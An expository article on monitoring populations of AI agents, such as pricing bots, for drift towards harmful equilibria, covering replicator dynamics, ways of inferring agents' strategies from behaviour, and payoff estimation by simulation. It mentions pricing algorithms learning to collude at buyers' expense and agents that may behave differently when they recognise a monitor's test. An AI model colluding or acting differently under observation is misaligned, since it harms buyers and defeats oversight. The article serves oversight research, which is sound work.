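# Monitoring the mix of strategies in populations of interacting AI agents

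## Strategies, population shares and harmful equilibria

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for a person or a firm, such as booking a trip or setting a shop's prices, and choose most of the steps themselves. Many now work in the same places. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts on October 21, 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the company's personal agent (Veiga, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, 2026). About 200 agents, including Muse, pay through a single digital wallet, Stripe's Link, according to Konrad (2026), in *Data*.

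AI agents' purchases are small so far. Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday of 2026, while its payments of all kinds over the same days a year earlier came to $40 billion, two thousand times as much (Landymore, 2026, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*). Most adults (54%) have tried AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle a transaction for them (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*).

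When agents repeatedly meet the same rivals, those that do badly tend to lose users or get new instructions, and the mix of behaviour in the market shifts. Anyone who oversees such a market would like to know early whether the mix is moving towards a state that hurts buyers, users or the agents' principals (the people and firms they act for).

Testing agents one at a time cannot settle this. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey by more than forty researchers, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that a system can work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm across a network. They divide group failures into miscoordination, where agents share a goal but fail to align their actions; conflict, where agents with different goals end up with less than they could all have had; and collusion, where agents cooperate when they should compete. Two of the seven risk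 factors they list bear directly on the mix of strategies: users and developers keep some agents and discard others, and agents adapt to one another in ways that can destabilise the whole group.

The survey recommends monitoring networks as well as individual systems, but this is difficult. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues observed in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) that different users and organisations control the agents, so perhaps no single party has access to the global state of the system. They add that agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, which often rules out human oversight in real time. The Cooperative AI Foundation seeks research on when groups of agents develop undesirable dynamics and how to monitor and stabilise them in its call for proposals, *Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks of Agents and Emergent Properties*. It expects results that carry over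 to advanced agents to be hard to get.

### What a monitor counts

A *strategy* is a rule that tells an agent what to do in each situation, including how to react to what others did. "Charge one cent less than the cheapest rival" is a strategy, but a price of $20 is not. An agent's reactions can matter more than anything it does at the start. Hammond and colleagues recount, as a harmless curiosity, how two simple pricing bots on Amazon in 2011 started with unremarkable prices but, by responding to each other, ended up offering a biology textbook for $24 million.

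A market may contain thousands of strategies that differ only in detail, so a monitor groups those that produce similar enough behavior into a *strategy type*. For example, a bot that undercuts rivals by one cent and a bot that undercuts them by two can count as the same type. Brand names don't reliably indicate type. Two copies of one assistant may bargain quite differently if their users instruct them differently, and products from competing companies may behave alike because they run on the same model. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power many agents. If so, one model update could quickly move a large part of the market from one type to another.

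The *population state* lists the share of agents using each type of strategy, and the shares sum to one. If 700 of 1,000 sellers' agents match prices and the other 300 undercut, the state is (0.7, 0.3). The state doesn't record which strategy each seller's agent uses.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a state in which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. For example, where everyone drives on the right, a driver who moves to the left alone only risks a crash. Driving on the left is equally an equilibrium, and either convention works well when all drivers share it. Hammond and colleagues tested a similar case with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They trained one copy on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules, under which cars yield to the opposite side. When paired, the two copies failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies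 without the special training.

### Price-matchers and undercutters

A market with only two strategy types is enough to show how a mix of strategies can drift. Sellers' agents meet in random pairs, and each pair competes for the same buyers. A *matcher* opens at a high price, then copies any change in its rival's price. An *undercutter* charges slightly less than its rival. The payoffs are profits per meeting, chosen for easy arithmetic rather than taken from a real market.

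| | Against a matcher | Against an undercutter |
|---|---|---|
| A matcher earns | 4 | 0 |
| An undercutter earns | 3 | c = 2 |

Two matchers keep the price high and split the customers. A matcher paired with an undercutter always matches the lower price one step late, so it sells nothing. Two undercutters push the price down and earn a smaller margin, c.

If x is the share of matchers, a matcher earns 4x on average and an undercutter earns 3x + c(1 − x), which is 2 + x when c = 2. Which type does better depends on how common each is, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

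*Replicator dynamics* turn these payoffs into a direction of travel. The assumption is that a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average:

dx/dt = x (matcher's payoff − average payoff)

The average is x times the matcher's payoff plus (1 − x) times the undercutter's. Substituting it gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(matcher's payoff − undercutter's payoff) = x(1 − x)[(1 + c)x − c]

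The first two factors are positive whenever both types are present, so the sign depends on the bracket, which is zero at x = c/(1 + c), or two thirds when c = 2. At 70% matchers, matchers earn 2.8 and undercutters 2.7, so matching spreads. At 60%, matchers earn 2.4 and undercutters 2.6, so undercutting spreads. A market that starts with more than two thirds matchers ends up with only matchers, and one that starts with a smaller share ends up with only undercutters.

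A strategy's share of the population can grow without any biological process. Firms copy a competitor's pricing tool, users switch assistants, developers withdraw a version that loses money, and learning algorithms shift towards strategies that have worked well. Hammond and colleagues liken such choices by developers, consumers and regulators to the forces that determine whether an organism survives and reproduces. The equation is a crude summary of these processes. It assumes a very large population, random meetings and a fixed set of strategies, though a new model release can change that set in a day.

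This market has three Nash equilibria. In the first, every seller matches, and one that switched to undercutting would earn 3 instead of 4. In the second, every seller undercuts, and one that switched to matching would earn 0 instead of 2. In the third, exactly two thirds of sellers match and both types earn about 2.67, so no seller gains by switching. This third equilibrium is unlikely to last in practice, because if a few more sellers match, matching earns more than undercutting and still more sellers take it up.

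The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced a concept that rules out such balances. A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, once nearly everyone uses it, a small group of newcomers playing anything else earns less than the incumbents. Formally, S is stable against T if S earns more against S than T does, or if they tie there and S earns more against T than T earns against itself. Matching and undercutting both pass this test. The two-thirds mix fails because matchers earn 4 against each other, while the mix earns only about 3.67 against them.

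An *attractor* is a state or cycle that the population moves towards, and its *basin* is the set of starting states from which it does so. All-matchers is an attractor whose basin is every share of matchers above two thirds, and all-undercutters is the attractor for every share below. In rock-paper-scissors, paper spreads when rock is common, scissors spread when paper is common, and under some learning rules the population cycles forever. Such behaviour is common enough among learning agents to be a real objection to analysing them in terms of equilibria at all. Hammond and colleagues cite work in which chaotic motion becomes typical as the number of agents grows. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) that an equilibrium in a society of adapting agents itself keeps changing. They still consider the main risk to be which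 equilibrium a system reaches, because small differences in the timing or scale of a deployment may decide which basin it falls into.

The boundary between basins can move while the shares stay the same. Suppose costs rise and two undercutters now earn only 1 each. The threshold c/(1 + c) drops from two thirds to one half. A market with 60% matchers, which had been moving towards all undercutters, now moves towards all matchers. The share is 60% immediately before and after the change, so a monitor needs to track payoffs as well as shares.

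### When an equilibrium is harmful

A *harmful equilibrium* is a state that agents have no individual reason to leave and that makes some named group much worse off than another attainable state would. A state is attainable if the same market could settle there, either under its present rules or under a rule change that the monitor specifies.

All-matchers is a harmful equilibrium when the named group is buyers. It is the best state for sellers, who earn 4 each, and the worst for buyers, who face the high price everywhere. All-undercutters is attainable because it is also an equilibrium of this market. The payoff table contains only sellers' profits, so the harm to buyers has to be measured separately. An analyst who ranked the two equilibria by the payoffs in the table would put all-matchers first and might even recommend steering towards it.

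In this example, a simple measure of harm is the share of buyers who pay the high price. If a share x of sellers match, buyers pay the high price only where two matchers meet, and every pair of sellers serves equally many buyers, then the share who pay it is x². This is 49% when 70% of sellers match and 81% when 90% do. Measuring harm in real markets requires data on prices and costs, and an estimate of what competition would have produced.

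Choosing whose losses make an equilibrium harmful is a value judgment. Sellers earn half as much among undercutters as among matchers, so an overseer working for the sellers would consider all-undercutters the harmful equilibrium. Competition law generally protects buyers in this case. The choice is less obvious on a platform where agents bargain for consumers on both sides. The overseer has to choose the group, and how much worse off it must be for an equilibrium to count as harmful, before looking at the data.

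A harmful equilibrium is similar to collusion, which Hammond and colleagues describe as generally secretive cooperation at the expense of other parties. But a harmful equilibrium requires no secrecy, agreement or intent. For example, pricing algorithms can learn to collude simply because collusion is profitable. The concept is also broader than collusion because the agents' own principals may be the ones harmed.

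In a social dilemma, each player gains by acting selfishly, but together they end up with less than if they had all shown restraint. In GovSim, a set of simulations that Hammond and colleagues summarise, language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on industrial pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases. A social dilemma may well end in a harmful equilibrium with the players as the named group, but the monitor can then see the loss in the players' own payoffs. The players also have a reason to welcome help, whereas matchers have strong reason to resist it.

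A bad state that ends on its own is not a harmful equilibrium. On May 6, 2010, the US stock market lost roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Fast trading algorithms added to the fall, but the market recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. The crash did real damage, but it was not an equilibrium. Circuit breakers suit this kind of event, but they would do little about high prices that every seller is content to keep.

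A harmful equilibrium can also arise without a faulty agent. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco when competing reservation agents make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms raise prices to meet the apparent demand. Fully booked restaurants are left with empty tables, even though every system works as specified. An audit that looks for a faulty agent will find none. Replacing one agent does not fix the problem either. In a market where sellers match each other's prices, for example, the price stays the same whichever seller is replaced.

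### What early warning requires

A warning has to come early enough before the change to leave time to act, and false alarms must not be too frequent. Even the two-strategy market shows why these requirements are harder to meet than they may seem.

Monitoring should aim to anticipate when the share of matchers will cross the threshold, which happens well before prices rise. Just above the two-thirds threshold, the two types earn almost the same, so their shares change slowly. The share of matchers takes about 1.4 of the equation's time units to climb from 68% to 70%, and 1.5 to climb from 80% to 90%. An estimate of a share near 68% from a random sample of 400 agents has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, more than the whole climb from 68% to 70%. The drift is therefore hardest to tell from noise when knowing about it would be most useful, which is one reason for interest in other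 signals, such as how quickly shares recover from small shocks.

The later an authority acts, the more sellers it must persuade to change strategy. When 68% of sellers are matchers, persuading just over 1% of all sellers to undercut brings the market back below the threshold, and competition then spreads undercutting without further help. At 90%, the authority has to persuade more than 23%. Once everyone matches, more than a third of all sellers must switch together, and each of them would lose by switching alone. Trivedi and colleagues warn that leaving a degraded equilibrium may be costly or impossible once habits and infrastructure have grown around it. The time available to the authority depends on how fast agents adopt strategies that work for others. That rate varies between populations, so a method that gives ample warning in one market may warn too late in a faster one.

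False alarms limit how useful these warnings are, because an alarm that rang every day would precede every change. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what the alarm triggers. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require pauses in trading between systems, or a return to earlier strategies, when behaviour passes set limits. Every mistaken pause would cost honest sellers money. A request for more data would cost them far less, so an overseer who starts with that can tolerate many more false alarms.

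## Inferring agents' strategies and their shares from behaviour

A monitor can usually see what agents do but not the rules they follow, and two different rules can produce the same actions for a long time. The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect (the selfish option). An agent that plays *always-cooperate* never defects, while one that plays *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. When these two play each other, they cooperate in every round, so a monitor cannot tell which is which even after a thousand rounds. A single defection by a partner would distinguish them, because tit-for-tat would defect in the next round and always-cooperate would keep cooperating.

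The same ambiguity matters in the price-matching example. Suppose some sellers always charge the high price. Among matchers, they look exactly like matchers. But an undercutter that meets one keeps all the customers. Since two sellers at the high price earn 4 each, the undercutter could earn nearly 8, instead of the 3 it earns against a matcher. A market full of matchers and a market full of sellers that always charge the high price would have identical prices until one seller tried a lower price. The high price would then soon collapse in the second market but persist in the first, which is an equilibrium that harms buyers.

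### Response profiles

A monitor can record how an agent responds in each kind of situation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the previous round has four possible outcomes: both cooperated, both defected, the agent exploited its partner, or the partner exploited the agent. For each outcome, the monitor calculates the share of times the agent cooperated in the next round. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) calls these four rates a strategic fingerprint.

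They computed fingerprints for language models in seven tournaments. Six of these began with 24 agents: two copies each of ten hand-coded strategies, an OpenAI model and a Google Gemini model. Every agent played every other, for a total of 276 matches. Each match had a fixed 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round. The organisers then multiplied each strategy's number of copies by the square of its score relative to the average, rounded the results to keep the total at 24, and played again, for five phases in all. The seventh tournament had 20 agents and added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. All these models are far behind today's, so their fingerprints are more useful for illustrating the method than as a guide to current agents.

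Three models cooperated in the seventh tournament at these rates:

| Outcome of previous round | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 99.6% | 98.7% | 99.2% |
| Partner exploited the agent | 47.3% | 62.6% | 9.1% |
| Agent exploited its partner | 32.3% | 64.7% | 15.9% |
| Both defected | 16.3% | 39.7% | 15.1% |

The three models behaved almost identically after mutual cooperation but differed widely after a defection. Claude was about seven times as likely as Gemini to resume cooperating with a partner that had just exploited it. An average cooperation rate would have hidden most of this difference, since all three models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves.

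A fingerprint is reliable only for situations the agent has faced often enough. In the tournament where matches ended with 75% probability after each round, the OpenAI model never defected first, so two of its four rates are undefined. A third, its 16.7% rate of cooperation after being exploited, comes from about six occasions. A monitor should therefore report the counts along with the rates. Fingerprints also change with the setting. Gemini cooperated 99.2% of the time after mutual cooperation when matches were long and never did so when they were very short, so a profile from one market may be useless in another. The four rates also describe only how an agent responds to the previous round. The hand-coded strategy *gradual* punishes each new defection with a longer run of defections, so its rates drift during a match.

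The tournaments could also be used to test classifiers, because the organisers know exactly how many copies of each strategy are present in each phase. A monitor could hide the labels, classify the agents from their moves alone and compare the estimated shares with the true ones. Payne and Alloui-Cros used the counts to study selection, but two of their tournaments would make good tests. In one, with the newer models and a 25% chance of ending, the counts didn't change over five phases, so any change in a classifier's estimates would be an error. The other had very short matches and ended with 16 copies of Gemini and 8 of *suspicious tit-for-tat*, a strategy that opens with a defection and then copies its partner. By then Gemini almost always defected. Two suspicious tit-for-tat agents also defect against each other forever, so a classifier would count 24 defectors of a single type. The monitor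 could find out that a third of them were willing to reciprocate only by observing them with a partner that cooperated.

### Estimating the shares of known strategies

The economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette studied the same problem with human players in 2011. In their version of the game, mutual defection gave each player 25 points, and mutual cooperation gave each 32, 40 or 48, depending on the treatment. If only one player defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. Their strategy frequency estimation method starts from a list of candidate strategies and estimates the fraction of players who use each.

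The calculation has three steps. The analyst first works out, for every agent and every candidate strategy, what that strategy would have done in each round given the history the agent actually saw. Agents sometimes make mistakes, so the analyst assumes that each follows its strategy except for a small error rate e. If a of an agent's choices agree with a candidate and b do not, the probability of the agent's record under that candidate is

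(1 − e)^a × e^b

For each agent, the analyst then averages these probabilities over the candidate strategies, weighting each by its unknown share. The analyst multiplies the averages for all agents together and looks for the shares and error rate that make the product as large as possible. Software such as *stratEst* finds them largely by iteration. It starts with a guess at the shares, computes how likely each agent is to be using each strategy, averages those probabilities across agents to get better shares, and repeats the last two steps until the shares barely change.

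Suppose the list contains only always-cooperate and tit-for-tat, with an error rate of 5%. If an agent and its partner have both cooperated for 20 rounds, the agent's record fits both strategies equally well and gives no information about their shares. If the partner then defects and the agent retaliates, the retaliation has a probability of 95% under tit-for-tat and 5% under always-cooperate, which favours tit-for-tat by 19 to 1. Two such moves favour it by 361 to 1.

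The reliability of the estimate therefore depends on the number of revealing rounds. If only 10 agents in a market of 100 ever meet a defection, and 6 of them retaliate, the estimated share of tit-for-tat is 61%. This estimate comes entirely from those 10 agents and has a standard error of about 17 percentage points. It also assumes that the other 90 resemble them, which may be false if defectors choose their victims.

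Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, ran into this difficulty in an experiment with 234 people, most of whom played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When players could chat before every round, always-cooperate best described 40% of those who faced the AI and 15% of those who faced another person. Tit-for-tat described 40% of those who faced a person and none of those who faced the AI. People may really trust an AI more, but the AI also rarely defected first, so its partners had little occasion to retaliate. Anwar and Georgalos therefore interpret the estimates as strategies consistent with the play, and do not claim to have cleanly separated unconditional from conditional cooperation.

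The list of candidate strategies is another weak point, because the method has to divide all agents among the strategies on it. Lists drawn from human experiments may not suit machines. Anwar and Georgalos describe work by Kasberger, Martin, Normann and Werner on Q-learning algorithms, simple programs that learn by trial and error. When the same two algorithms stayed paired, they often sustained cooperation with a cycling rule, win-shift-lose-shift, that people hardly ever use. Without that rule on the list, the method would have assigned those algorithms to other strategies. The usual version also assumes that all agents make mistakes at the same rate. *Heterogeneous trembles and model selection in the strategy frequency estimation method* (Bland, 2025) relaxes this assumption, which seems worthwhile for AI agents because some are much more erratic than others.

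A related approach is to train a classifier on simulated games. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) simulated games between four known strategies, with an error rate of either 0 or 5%, and trained several kinds of model to recognise the strategy from the moves. They then applied the best one to language models playing ten-round games in English and Vietnamese. The language sometimes made as much difference as the choice of model, which is another reason not to infer an agent's strategy from the brand of its model.

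They kept only classifications with a probability above 0.9, which is sensible for describing individual agents but can badly distort shares. Suppose a market has 80 cooperative agents and 20 that always defect. The defectors can be identified at once, while perhaps only half of the cooperative agents ever face a situation that shows which cooperative strategy they use. Defectors then make up a third of the 60 agents with a confident label, although they are only a fifth of the market. A monitor should keep the doubtful agents in the count and split each between types according to its probabilities. The scores in *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) should not be read as population shares either, because they measure how well each classic strategy fits a language model's play and need not sum to one.

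### Clustering without fixed types

Clustering does not require a predefined list of strategies, so it also finds groups that match no textbook strategy. The analyst describes each agent by a set of numbers, such as its response rates and its opening move, and groups agents whose numbers are similar.

These groups are unlabelled, however. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) addresses this by using 13 hand-coded strategies as reference points in the same space as the language models. Every model also played against these same strategies, so differences between models cannot come from differences in their opponents.

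A monitor could use the second idea by running a test seller that occasionally undercuts the others for a short time. This would create the rare situations in which sellers that match price cuts behave differently from sellers that always charge the high price. These tests must stay small enough not to move the market, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

The meaning of the clusters depends on the choice of coordinates. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran 13 agents for a week on Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents. Five agents with the same model but different personality files averaged from 9 to 261 words per contribution. Five with the default personality but different models averaged from 92 to 216. Clustering agents on these word counts would group them by how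 much they write, and would probably reveal nothing about how they react to a rival's price cut.

If the analyst reclusters the agents every month, the boundaries between clusters shift, and a type's share can change even though no agent behaves differently. Fixed boundaries prevent this but miss new types. A reasonable compromise is to track trends with fixed boundaries and separately count the agents that fit no existing cluster. A sudden rise in that count would be worth investigating, even before anyone knows what those agents are doing.

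### Breaks in one firm's conduct

A monitor with a long record of a firm's conduct can also look for when that conduct changed. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did this for petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers looked for changes in the detailed price data that Germany's transparency rules make available. Pricing software can use the same data to track rivals' prices.

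Clark and Ershov (2023) describe the procedure in a shorter article, also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. For each station, the researchers tracked four markers: the number of price changes a day, the speed of response to competitors, and the sensitivity of prices to crude oil shocks and to local weather. They then tested each week as a possible break, using an F-statistic to measure how much better two separate descriptions, one before that week and one after, fit the data than a single description of the whole period. The week with the highest F-statistic was the best candidate for a break. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its four markers had their best candidates within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test.

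Some of these matches could be coincidences, since even a random series has a week with the highest F-statistic. If the highest F-statistics of four unrelated markers fell in random weeks of a 100-week period, at least two would be within four weeks of each other roughly 40% of the time. A monitor that copies the method should therefore require each break to be too large to be explained by chance. However, most of the breaks occurred in the summer of 2017, when vendors were promoting the software, whereas random dates would be spread evenly over the period. This is good evidence that the method detected real adoption, although it doesn't confirm the label of any single station.

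Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To account for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. They reasoned that headquarters often help pay for new technology. According to Clark and Ershov, adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. The published study finds an increase only at stations that had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Clark and Ershov estimate that increase at almost 40% relative to markets where no station adopted.

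A break shows that behaviour changed, but not what it changed to. In markets where every station had adopted, the researchers found that stations became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, and no more likely to follow a price rise. A matcher does both, but it is the response to cuts that makes undercutting unprofitable. For a monitor, the more worrying result may be that margins in these small markets rose only after the last station had adopted, so tracking prices alone would not have revealed the earlier changes in the mix.

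Break detection needs a record of an agent's past behaviour, so it cannot classify an agent that arrived last week. It also needs data from after the change, which delays any warning. Without a list of actual adopters, nobody can measure how often it is wrong. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software. Such a census would supply true labels for checking the method.

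### How classification errors distort shares

Any of these methods will misclassify some agents. Suppose a monitor looks for agents of one particular type, recognises 90% of them (its sensitivity), and wrongly flags 5% of all other agents. If p is the true share, the share it reports is

0.90p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.85p

A true share of 10% appears as 13.5%, and a true share of 15% appears as 17.75%. The errors inflate both figures and shrink the difference between them from 5 points to 4.25. If the error rates are known, subtracting 5 percentage points from the reported share and dividing by 0.85 removes the bias, which turns 17.75% back into 15%.

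The correction does not restore the lost precision. Suppose the monitor compares two independent samples to detect the rise from 10% to 15%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting the rise when it has occurred. With a perfect classifier, it would need about 690 agents in each period. With these errors, it needs about 1,140, or two thirds more. These sample sizes apply to a single planned comparison. A monitor that checks every day needs a sequential test, which allows for repeated looks at the data.

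Uncertainty about the error rates is a bigger problem. For example, a model update that makes other agents look slightly more like the type in question could raise the false positive rate from 5% to 10%. The reported share would then rise from 13.5% to 18% with the true share still at 10%, slightly more than if the true share had risen to 15%. Increasing the sample size would not reveal the mistake. The monitor has to keep retesting its classifier on agents whose strategies it knows.

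Even that may not be enough, because the classifier's error rates can depend on the mix of strategies in the population. As matchers take over a market, undercutting becomes rare and sellers face fewer situations that reveal their strategies. The classifier therefore becomes less accurate as the market approaches the harmful equilibrium. A monitor could compensate by using more test sellers when price cuts become rare.

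### Who counts as the population

A strategy's share depends on which agents are counted as the population, and this can be hard to decide, as it is for Moltbook. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments made on the site between its launch on January 27 and October 6, 2026. The site reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, but only 184,909, about 12%, ever posted or commented. The number active in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than a factor of ten. The security firm Wiz counted only about 17,000 human operators behind the registered accounts, an average of 88 agents each.

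*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49,891 of the 53,809 agents with at least five actions, or 92.7%, stopped during the first 40 days. The paper counts an agent as stopped if it did nothing in the last two days of that period, so some of these agents may have come back. Turnover on this scale can change the mix of strategies even if no agent changes its own. Suppose 20% of 10,000 agents are matchers, and half of the matchers leave along with 90% of the other agents. Matchers then make up 56% of those who remain. This change matters to buyers, but it is not evidence that agents are learning to match. To distinguish turnover from learning, a monitor should compute changes separately for the agents present in both periods.

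Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found little sign that agents on Moltbook learned from one another. They represented each post as a list of numbers that captures its meaning. The average of each day's posts soon became almost identical to the next day's. But individual posts stayed very different from one another, and agents' posts did not become more like the average, the posts they had commented on, or their own posts that had earned the most votes. The study covers only Moltbook's first weeks and measures topics and wording rather than strategies, but it shows why a stable average is weak evidence of a stable population. An average cooperation rate of 50% can come from agents that each cooperate at random half the time, or from a population in which half always cooperate and half never do. The population can change from one to the other while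 the average stays the same.

A platform's operators can also change how agents behave. Moltbook agents regularly download a file of instructions from the site and carry them out. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that daily posts fell by half after this file was redesigned in early March. Anyone monitoring the site should log such edits, or they may mistake the effect of a rule change for a spontaneous shift in strategies.

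Agents that share an operator often share instructions, so they are not independent observations. If a sample includes all 88 agents of each operator it draws, and the correlation between agents of the same operator is only 0.1, the required sample in the earlier calculation rises from 1,140 agents to about 11,000. When a few operators run most of the agents, it makes more sense to sample operators.

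The monitor also has to decide how much weight to give each agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues found one agent with 58,995 actions, half of them less than about a hundredth of a second apart. De Marzo and colleagues found that spam bots had flooded 0.8% of posts, which held about half of all stored comments. They excluded those posts, which suits a study of ordinary conversation. But a market monitor cannot exclude an agent that places half of the orders, however mechanical its behaviour.

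Take a market with 10 large sellers that match prices and 90 small ones that undercut. Each matcher sells 90 units at $30, and each undercutter sells 10 units at $20. Matchers are then 10% of agents, account for 50% of transactions and take in 60% of the money. All three figures are correct, but they answer different questions:

- The share of agents, or better of operators, shows how many decision-makers would have to change course.
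- The share of transactions is closer to what replicator dynamics require, since a strategy's payoff depends on how often it meets each of the others.
- The share of money is the best guide to how much buyers are exposed to high prices.

Weighting by money makes the estimate less precise, because a few large sellers dominate it. In this market, the 100 sellers give an estimate only as precise as about 26 equally weighted sellers would. The monitor should fix its weights before looking at the data, since a rise in matchers' share of the money may just mean that one large matcher had a good month.

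## Estimating the payoffs between strategies by simulation

In the price-matching example, where the market is heading depends on whether matchers or undercutters earn more at the current mix, so it can't be predicted just from the fact that 65% of sellers match prices. Earnings in real markets are rarely available because firms keep their profits private. Sales records cover only past mixes, so they don't show what each strategy would earn at a mix that has not yet occurred, which is what a warning requires.

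*Empirical game-theoretic analysis* (EGTA) estimates the missing payoffs by simulation. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) traces the method back about 25 years, to simulations of bidding agents and pricing bots. Researchers have since applied it to auctions, financial markets, cyber-security and poker.

### The EGTA loop

The analyst works through five steps:

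1. Choose a few strategy types.
2. Simulate the market many times with each combination of them.
3. Average what each type earned in each combination. The table of averages is the *empirical game*.
4. Solve the table for its equilibria.
5. Look for a strategy outside the table that would earn more than the incumbents at one of these equilibria. If there is one, add it and return to step 2.

Wellman and colleagues illustrate the early steps with three bidders who compete for three goods, sold one after another. Each bidder offers a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of what a good is worth to it. That gives ten combinations, and the researchers simulated each 10,000 times. When all three bid 0.3, each earns 51.5. A bidder that switched to 0.5 would earn 44.2, and one that switched to 0.7 would earn 28.9, so nobody gains by switching and the combination is an equilibrium. When one bids 0.3 and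 the others bid 0.7, each high bidder earns 25.6 but could earn 39.8 by dropping to 0.3.

The difference, 14.2, is the *regret* of that state, the most that any agent could gain by changing only its own strategy. An exact Nash equilibrium has zero regret. Because simulated payoffs always contain some error, analysts usually settle for an *approximate equilibrium*, or ε-equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a small ε this way.

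A population can move away from a mix even when regret is low. In the price-matching example with 70% matchers, matchers earn 2.80 and the average seller earns 2.77, so the regret is only 0.03. The market still drifts to all matchers. The highest regret of any mix in that market is one third, at one third matchers, so an analyst who tolerated a regret of 0.34 would count every possible mix as an approximate equilibrium.

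### The number of combinations

Twenty agents with five strategies each can choose them in 5²⁰ ways, or about 95 trillion. If the agents are interchangeable, only the number using each strategy matters. The number of combinations of n agents and k strategies is then

C(n + k − 1, n) = C(24, 20) = 10,626

Simulating all of these combinations would still take one computer 20 years if each combination needed 1,000 simulations and each simulation took a minute. With ten strategies instead of five, there would be about 10 million combinations. Analysts have three main ways to avoid simulating them all.

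Player reduction replaces the agents with a few players who each stand for a group. With four players who control five agents each, the 10,626 combinations shrink to 70. But a whole group now switches strategy at once, which can change what is profitable. For example, in the version of the price-matching market where two undercutters earn only 1 each, it is an equilibrium for all 20 sellers to undercut, since a lone matcher earns 0. If the model instead has two players who control ten sellers each, and one player switches to matching, each of its sellers meets another matcher in 9 of 19 pairings and earns about 1.9 on average. The switch is profitable, so the model misses a real equilibrium.

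Deviation-preserving reduction fixes this by having each player control a single agent while the other players represent all the remaining agents. It keeps every equilibrium in which all agents use the same strategy. Wellman and colleagues report that it worked well in simulated financial markets with up to 216 agents, although in the worst case its error can be arbitrarily large. The method also covers only a few mixes. With four players, the share of other agents using a strategy can only be zero, one third, two thirds or one. If a price war breaks out once a tenth of sellers undercut, simulating those mixes won't reveal that threshold.

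Regression fits a curve to the payoffs of the combinations already simulated and uses it to estimate the rest. In the auction example, averaging the payoffs of bidding 0.3 and 0.5 against two rivals bidding 0.3 gives an estimate of 47.85 for bidding 0.4, while simulating that case directly gave 50.48. A bidder that switched from 0.3 to 0.4 would therefore lose about 1.0, rather than the estimated 3.65. The estimate is right that switching lowers the bidder's payoff, but it makes the equilibrium look much more secure than it is. Regression is likely to be least accurate where payoffs change abruptly, which is often where a monitor most needs accurate estimates.

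Selective sampling simulates only the combinations needed to check a promising state. To check whether 20 agents would all stay with one of five strategies, the analyst simulates that combination and the four in which one agent switches. Checking a mix of two strategies takes 81 combinations, less than 1% of the total. One search rule always picks the state with the lowest regret found so far and simulates another deviation from it. Such a search can confirm an equilibrium with few simulations, but it cannot rule out others. A monitor that stops at the first equilibrium may find the competitive one and miss the harmful one.

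### How many simulations are enough

In *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) proved that if every payoff in the table is within ε of its true value, any equilibrium of the estimated game is a 2ε-equilibrium of the true one, meaning that no agent can gain more than 2ε by switching strategies. The factor of two arises because this gain is the difference between the agent's payoffs before and after switching, and each can be wrong by ε.

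The number of simulations this takes follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to stray from its true value. Let R be the gap between the highest and lowest possible payoff, K the number of payoffs in the table, and δ the acceptable risk that any of them is off by more than ε. Then each combination needs

m ≥ R² ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

simulations. In the price-matching market K is 4. If the profit from a single meeting always lies between 0 and 4, a 95% chance of getting all four payoffs within 0.1 takes about 4,060 simulated meetings per combination. Halving the error quadruples that number. A larger table raises it much less, because K enters only through a logarithm. With 20 agents, five strategies and the same range of payoffs, the table has 44,275 entries, and each combination needs about 11,500 simulations. The trouble is that there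 are 10,626 combinations, so the total is about 122 million.

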